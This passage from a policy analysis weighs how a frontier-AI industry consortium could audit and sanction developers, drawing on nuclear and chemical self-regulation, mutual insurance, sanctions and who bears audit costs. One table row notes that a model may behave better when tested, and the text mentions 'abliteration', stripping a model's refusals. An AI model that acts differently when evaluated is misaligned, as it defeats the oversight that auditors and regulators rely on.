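| One company's disaster hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Very little in INPO's early years | Intensely |
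| Outsiders inspect every member | Not at first | Yes | No; some companies invite evaluators |
| Members pay for one another's accidents | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator can stop operations | In some cases | Yes | In Europe; not routinely in the United States |

Frontier AI is like nuclear power in the first two rows of the table. Developers have a real incentive to cooperate, because a serious accident at one could bring hostile laws on all of them and frighten their customers. But concern for a shared reputation also produced Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving public perception instead of the members' conduct.

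The largest difference is that AI developers compete with each other. In the 1980s most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so one utility could send an engineer to show another how to run a safer control room without losing customers to it. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training systems would learn things that are very valuable to Anthropic. Peer review by competitors' staff suits AI developers poorly, so a consortium would have to use its own inspectors or independent auditors. The chief executives' meeting could still work if it covered only safety grades.

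The lack of a regulator matters just as much. Neither SAFA, as reported, nor the White House accord, which has no penalties, is backed by an agency like the NRC. A developer that fell as far below standard as Peach Bottom did could carry on even if other developers told it every few months that it was falling short.

### The available sanctions

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They must be outsiders so that companies cannot use the sanctions against rivals, and they must know enough to judge what a company has done. Possible sanctions differ in how much they would hurt a developer and in whether a private body can impose them.

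| Sanction | What the developer loses | Does it need a law? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers' and investors' confidence | No, if members agree to it in advance |
| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | No |
| Fine | Money | A private fine needs only a contract; a public one needs a law |
| Loss of certification | Sales to buyers that require the certificate | No, unless the certificate is to be compulsory |
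| Exclusion from procurement | Government contracts | Often not, because agencies can set many purchasing terms themselves |
| Loss of market access | All sales of the model | Yes |

Publishing audit results is the easiest way to put pressure on members. It works best when readers can compare companies, so a consortium could publish every member's result on the same day in the same format. Anthropic has published a share prospectus and would have to answer investors' questions about a failed audit. But if most customers choose a model for its price and performance, a bad safety grade may hurt a company less than a late release.

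Expelling a company carries the antitrust risk of shutting out a rival. It also ends the consortium's access to the company it is most worried about, and that company no longer has to report incidents. A body whose only penalty is expulsion will hesitate to use it, as the chemical association did. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as more frequent audits at the member's expense, then a public warning, then suspension from votes and committees.

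Private fines set by contract are hard to collect. A member can refuse to pay and resign, and American courts may decline to enforce a contractual payment that punishes a company without compensating anyone. The consortium could make refusal harder by having each member deposit money with a neutral bank when it joins. The deposit would have to be about $554 million to outweigh the illustrative delay at a 50% chance of detection, which is more than any company is likely to deposit voluntarily.

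Consortium members could use SB 53 to make breaches of their common standard subject to state fines without a new law. The act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so members could agree to copy the standard into theirs. A developer that broke the standard would then also break California law. The fine would still be small, but the state's attorney general could investigate, and a company would have more trouble dismissing a finding that it broke the law than a complaint from its trade body.

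A certificate is valuable to a developer only if buyers demand it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence, and to insist that developers carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If hospitals and banks adopted the same terms, losing a certificate could cost a developer the $553 million required under the earlier calculation. Procurement puts less pressure on a company that sells mainly to consumers. A government that relies on one developer's model for defence may also be unwilling to stop buying it. Officials could also use procurement to reward political allies.

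Denying market access is the only sanction here whose severity automatically grows with the company's size. Suppose a developer skips a 30-day test, and a regulator punishes it by keeping its next model off the market for 60 days. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is a 30-day delay, which cancels the gain from cheating whether each day is worth $9 million or $90 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the ban would have to last 120 days. Legislators would not need to estimate a company's profits or keep raising the maximum fine. The ban would also hurt customers, who would wait longer for a model that might be safe. A regulator should therefore let the company end the ban early by passing the test and paying a fine.

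### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to follow standards even where no regulator imposes penalties. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (*Lawfare*, 22 September 2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that frontier companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. With the companies' own money at risk, the mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani consider the courts too slow and poorly equipped for the job, because most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

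*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can regulate the companies they cover. An insurer can charge careless companies more, refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, inspect its clients, and reject a claim if the client broke the terms of its policy. Ordinary insurers often do little of this, because a competitor can win over a client they have made safer. A mutual has a stronger incentive because its owners pay for one another's accidents and share any surplus. They also often know enough about the business to recognise a bad excuse. Trout finds that nearly all the prominent successes of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals.

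Fierce competitors can still insure themselves through a mutual. Many of the largest American law firms do so although they compete for the same clients, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes in a post on shared liability for AI companies.

Trout doubts that frontier developers would form such an insurer voluntarily, and proposes a law requiring them to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The law would also ban cover from a company's own insurance subsidiary, which Google and Microsoft could otherwise use to insure themselves without any outsider checking their safety. If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could make commercial insurers cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

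Suppose six developers each buy $2 billion of cover for an annual premium of 8% of that limit, or $160 million. (Trout reports that insurers might charge 6% to 10% for policies of a few hundred million dollars.) If a company that fails its audit pays a quarter more, the surcharge is $40 million, much less than the $277 million it could gain by skipping the 30-day test. Higher premiums alone would therefore not be enough to make members comply. Refusing cover would be enough, but only if the law required developers to have insurance before releasing a model. The mutual would then in effect control market access.

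Sharing losses would do more to make members comply. If one member caused a $2 billion loss and the six divided it equally, each would pay about $333 million, including the five that had done nothing wrong. Those five would have good reason to send inspectors before an accident and to vote for strict conditions.

An insurer covering the whole industry might also prefer standards to stay low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that such an insurer could keep claims down by making sure that every member meets the usual standard and that nobody raises it. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Legislators would have to impose that too.

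Kvist, Dattani and Trout, who wrote the *Lawfare* article, have a commercial interest in the idea. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout works with it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, also by the three of them, describes AIUC's business as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risks. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million and had its own standard, AIUC-1. A law that made AI insurance compulsory would probably enlarge AIUC's market, even if the frontier developers' mutual never hired it. Trout says that AIUC did not fund the 2025 paper. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* makes the related criticism of AIUC and a competitor that evaluation data are no longer independent when the evaluator is also the insurer.

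### Losses too large to insure

Commercial insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reported in September 2026 that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage caused by AI. Trout expects the commercial market to fail for frontier developers if they must carry much more than $500 million of cover. A mutual would fill part of the gap, but it would have only six members to spread risk across, and a flaw shared by their models could lead all six to claim at once.

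The limit on cover also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose the 30-day test would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The test is worth $20 million to a mutual that pays at most $2 billion, so on financial grounds alone the mutual would not ask a member to give up $277 million for it. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the test is worth $1 billion to society. Trout thinks that a high enough limit would do little harm, because companies would not take more care beyond a certain level of damage. In this example, the limit would have to be about $28 billion before the mutual had a financial reason to require the test.

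Pricing such a policy would also be partly guesswork. Trout compares cases from other industries and finds that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They do badly with dangers nobody has thought of, as with terrorism before September 2001. An AI insurer could be required to look systematically for new threats, which would at least turn some unforeseen dangers into known ones.

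Several proposals would add further layers of funding to cover losses. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) suggests compulsory private insurance, then an industry-funded pool, then federal reinsurance for the largest losses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The plan described on Oxford Law Blogs would instead make the other frontier companies liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company cannot pay for, which would give them a reason to monitor one another even without a formal insurer.

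A government guarantee would help victims, but it would also spare developers part of the cost of an accident. Trout cites the American oil-spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The federal government could avoid this in an AI guarantee by basing each developer's fee on its latest audit and refusing to cover any model whose developer had skipped a required test.

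## Who benefits and who pays

A consortium's costs and benefits fall on different people. A developer pays for an audit that mainly benefits outsiders, and a start-up may pay nearly as much for an audit as a company thousands of times its size. Knowing what each group would gain or lose from a design makes it easier to judge that group's support or opposition.

### Large developers

The largest developers can easily afford the fees. In the earlier example of a company with Anthropic's revenue, delaying a new model cost about $9 million a day, so a $5 million annual audit would pay for itself if it prevented one day of unplanned delay. Planned delays, disclosures and the risk of failing an audit cost these companies much more than the fee. They have several reasons to accept those costs, and a consortium could satisfy some without the others.

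One reason is that the supervised body the Treasury helped to design would have given Anthropic and OpenAI more certainty after the government's interventions in the summer of 2026, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. SAFA would give them less, because a pass from a private body would not stop officials from imposing export controls the next day.

Large developers would also like to avoid a different law in every state. Axios reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want a single American system. This would save legal work, since California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. A private consortium cannot override state laws, but companies could cite a working one as a reason for Congress to do so. If Congress overrode those laws and left the consortium voluntary, developers could drop commitments that had replaced their legal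 duties.

Protection from liability is a less certain benefit. A developer sued over an accident could use a good audit to argue that it had taken reasonable care, but a bad audit would help the person suing. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, six other companies and the leaders of nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, the policymakers accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect the people harmed and to give AI companies legal certainty. Those aims can conflict, since a rule that made developers pay for all the damage their models cause would be quite certain but probably not what the companies want.

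### Shared reputation

Developers also have a shared reputation to protect. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how much one chemical company's accident cost its rivals. They identified 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed somebody, and followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. They excluded the Bhopal disaster because it was so extreme.

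Share prices move for many reasons, so they first estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is

*AR* = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *R* is the company's actual return, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, and *a* and *b* describe the company's usual relationship to the market. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident. An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share price. Other companies in the same industry also lost value, but the size of the loss depended on the period.

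| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980–1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985–1989, after Bhopal | About 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, after Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not explain the fall after 1989. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association did more harm to the rest of the industry than a similar accident at a non-member, by about 0.8 percentage points. That difference disappeared after the programme began.

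Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution any faster, so something else must have calmed investors. Barnett and King suggest it was outreach. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Barnett and King did not measure the outreach directly, so this explanation is less certain than the finding about share prices.

If a rival's accident cut the value of a $500 billion AI company by the same 1.1%, the company would lose $5.5 billion, about a thousand times the price of a $5 million audit. Nobody has measured this effect in AI, but developers have a selfish reason to pay for a consortium. They might, however, protect that money with tours and publicity that don't make any model safer.

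Companies that stay out may also benefit. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care even though members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of data to test why, and found signs that they joined to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry rather than to get benefits reserved for members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might likewise pay for SAFA even if Meta benefited without paying.

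### Small and open-weight developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose every developer needs an audit that costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

The burden on the smallest company is 2,500 times the burden on the largest. In practice, a small company has fewer models and staff to examine, so its audit should cost less. But even a $500,000 audit, which is within the estimated range for the most basic level of AI audit, would take 2.5% of the small company's revenue.

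Financial audits in the United States have also cost smaller companies more relative to their revenue. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, made managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls. Section 404(b) makes many companies pay an auditor to check that assessment. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress. Companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. The smaller companies therefore paid about nine times as much relative to revenue, although these fees cover the whole audit, not just the work the act added.

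More recent evidence is consistent with this. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. In GAO's sample of 98 companies that outgrew their exemption from Section 404(b), audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies, but GAO found similar results in other studies. One biotechnology company expected its fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million, and its own staff and systems to cost another $400,000.

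Supporters of a frontier standards body reply that small companies would be exempt. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that under the Hassabis plan, developers of models below the frontier, such as start-ups and universities, would not have to take part. This answers the objection for most start-ups. For example, a company that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model would not need a frontier audit.

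Exempting developers below the frontier would not help a small company that builds an excellent model. Hassabis would define the frontier by benchmark scores, so a developer with $20 million in revenue would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor to Google. Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem in 2020 by exempting many companies with annual revenue below $100 million, including biotechnology firms with high valuations but little to sell yet. An AI body could not safely copy that rule, because a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

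Being exempt may also cost companies money. GAO cites research suggesting that young companies with lighter disclosure duties had to sell their first shares at a larger discount because investors knew less about them. A hospital might similarly demand a lower price for a model without a certificate, or refuse to buy it. Some compliance costs also begin before an exemption ends. In GAO's sample, audit fees rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before companies lost it, and some companies had evidently begun to prepare.

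The exemption has disadvantages for investors too. Exempt companies were about half of those filing accounts with the SEC, but they issued 62% of the corrections to published accounts in 2023. The missing audits may not have caused the errors, since exempt companies are usually smaller or younger. From 2014 to 2016, small exempt companies made serious corrections about as often as medium-sized companies that had the full audit, while young companies with a special exemption made them more often. When some members of Congress wanted to exempt larger companies, SEC staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection for investors, according to Claims Journal (2011).

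An AI consortium could apply its rules to small frontier developers and spread the cost among companies. If two audits cost $10 million in total and each company paid in proportion to its revenue, a company earning $20 million would pay about $4,000 and one earning $50 billion would pay the rest. This would make the consortium more dependent on its largest funder, and the small company would still have to cover its internal costs, which are substantial. In one study that GAO analysed, auditors' fees made up slightly less than half of what companies spent complying with Section 404.

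Open-weight developers face a further burden, because a standard may require their models to be safe even after users remove the safeguards. In the Paris text, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests. It also says that efforts to address this danger should preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral signed it, as did Cohere, two months after its chief executive accused the largest developers of forming a cartel. Smaller companies may therefore accept common rules more readily when governments take part and the largest developers do not write the text alone.

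Small developers could also gain from a consortium. Free testing software would save them from building their own, and a certificate could persuade a bank to try an unfamiliar company. Barnett and King explain that such a signal works only if weak performers find it too costly to qualify and somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, checks that members follow the rules. Responsible Care had no outside auditor in the years they studied, and it gave members no special protection.

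### Business customers and insurers

A bank that buys an AI model has to find out whether criminals could use it against the bank or make it leak customers' data. At present, each buyer questions the developer separately and gets the developer's own answers. A shared audit would save buyers some of that work and make products easier to compare. Wall Street firms wanted the Treasury's proposal as a way to reduce AI's cybersecurity risks. According to Claims Journal, it would also have given them a larger role in setting the standards.

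Customers would probably pay some of the cost through higher prices. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue passed on the full cost of a $5 million audit, a customer's $100 bill would rise by one cent. Delays in releasing better models would hurt customers more than the higher prices, especially if a test kept a useful product off the market for a month.

Buyers could also put too much trust in a certificate. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Around the time of the errors, auditors had warned of serious weaknesses in financial controls at 34% of these companies but had approved the controls at the other 66%. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot should still run its own tests, even if the developer has passed an audit.

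Insurers need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones. Barnett and King recount that after Bhopal, some underwriters became wary of anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. One broker said the disaster had given them "an excuse to say no". Many American insurers are now excluding AI damage in much the same way. Good audits would let insurers cover some developers and refuse others, which would help both insurers and careful developers.

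### The public

The public has the most to gain if a consortium prevents a disaster. The public's other benefits depend on which harms the consortium tests for.

| Harm | Do companies' joint plans cover it? | Could an auditor test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, by having the model attack a practice network |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly, through tests of knowledge and safeguards |
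| Loss of control over AI | Yes | Partly, though a model may behave better when tested |
| Loss of privacy | Seldom | Yes, by trying to extract personal data |
| Dependence on chatbots | Seldom | Partly, but auditors would need data on how people use the product |
| Loss of jobs | No | Hardly, because it depends on employers as well as the model |

The texts that companies have signed or proposed, including the White House accord, deal mostly with the dangers at the top of the table. The declaration on Government.nl lists the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It does not mention privacy, employment or people who become dependent on a chatbot.

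There are good reasons to keep the list this short. The dangers on it could kill many people, only a few companies' models pose them, and a new body with 50 staff cannot study everything. Legislatures are also better placed to deal with unemployment, since they control taxes, benefits and training. But these reasons do not explain why privacy and dependence are missing. Some existing benchmarks already grade chatbots on privacy and self-harm. An auditor with access to usage records could also check whether a chatbot discourages lonely users from ending a conversation. Companies have less reason to volunteer for that test, because long conversations may be good for business.

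Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. Leaving out other harms would matter more if Congress overrode state laws on all AI harms in return for a consortium that tested for only three. People worried about a child's use of a chatbot would lose their state's protection and get nothing in its place. Congress could avoid this by overriding state laws only on the harms the consortium tests for.

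The public also has little say in how much risk is acceptable. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) quotes Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans wanted federal regulation immediately and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. The support for a pause is hard to interpret, because some people may have wanted to pause data centre construction but not AI development. The support for federal regulation suggests that most Americans would not consider a private body like SAFA enough.

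### The US government

A supervised consortium would tell the government what new models can do before anyone else can use them, and the industry would pay for most of the testing. Officials also hope that a settled process will help American companies stay ahead of China. Claims Journal reported that officials sped up their work on AI oversight in July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and shares in AI companies fell. But David Sacks, who advises Trump, drew the opposite lesson and blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models.

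The government would give up some freedom in return. Published standards would make interventions like those of summer 2026 easier to predict, but also to challenge. An official who wanted to block a model that had passed every test would have to explain why.

The security risk is a larger drawback. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a body able to examine every developer's unreleased models would become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. They warn that if the intelligence agencies took too much control, the body would serve them and lose its value as a public safeguard. They also warn that if the government kept the agencies too far away, nobody might examine the most dangerous abilities properly, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary. FINRA offers no guide here because its inspections of brokers have never produced national security secrets.

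### Other countries

People around the world use American models, but other governments have little control over them. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. A body that could limit access to frontier models, as Altman has proposed, would give the country leading it similar power over hospitals, banks and researchers in other countries. Those countries therefore have an interest in both who runs the tests and whether the tests are good.

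Norway and Finland led the most prominent response. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders and ministers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get expert help. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and call states together when models reach agreed levels of capability.

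By the next day the signatories came from 21 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Companies build most frontier models in countries that had not signed, and the signatories could not carry out their main demands without those countries.

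Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris text seven weeks later. It is less demanding, with no plan for a new international institution and only a commitment to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. It is more practical in other respects, because the signatories agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a shared public collection of test methods. A country without its own testing institute could use both the results and the methods.

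Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a planned "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
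- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims are still too general for an auditor to apply. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies. That could give governments technical advice from a source that neither American companies nor the US government controls. But the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block or weaken the compact.

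Few governments outside the United States have an obvious reason to let an American industry body decide what is safe. ITPro doubts that foreign companies would submit to American approval just to enter the American market. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. American allies may object less to the tests, but a test written in English by Californian companies could miss a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. An industry body could win some trust by letting foreign institutes repeat its tests and by giving them the results before release. It would have more trouble persuading other countries that it would fail an American model that was ahead of its Chinese rivals.

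### The auditors

Compulsory audits would create a market for auditors. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord spent $5 million a year on audits, the $30 million total would be enough to employ 75 specialists at $400,000 each. Audits of smaller developers and of companies that use AI in medicine or finance could eventually bring in much more.

Success would burden the auditors too. Independence rules would stop them from selling consulting to the companies they audit, and anyone who relied on a mistaken audit might sue them. Many of today's evaluators are non-profits that choose their own research questions, and repeating the same checks for every client would leave them less time for that research. Auditors would also compete with government institutes for staff. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier models well the scarcest resource of all,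 and private companies already employ many of them.

Auditors who depend on a client may be too lenient, but they also have a reason to make the work longer than necessary. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours its auditor spent on testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and its fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The company had not grown nearly as much. The committee member blamed changing demands from the PCAOB, but PCAOB officials replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. This is one company's account, and some of the extra work may have been worthwhile. An AI consortium could find out which checks are worthwhile by publishing the hours auditors spent on each type and the number of serious faults they found.
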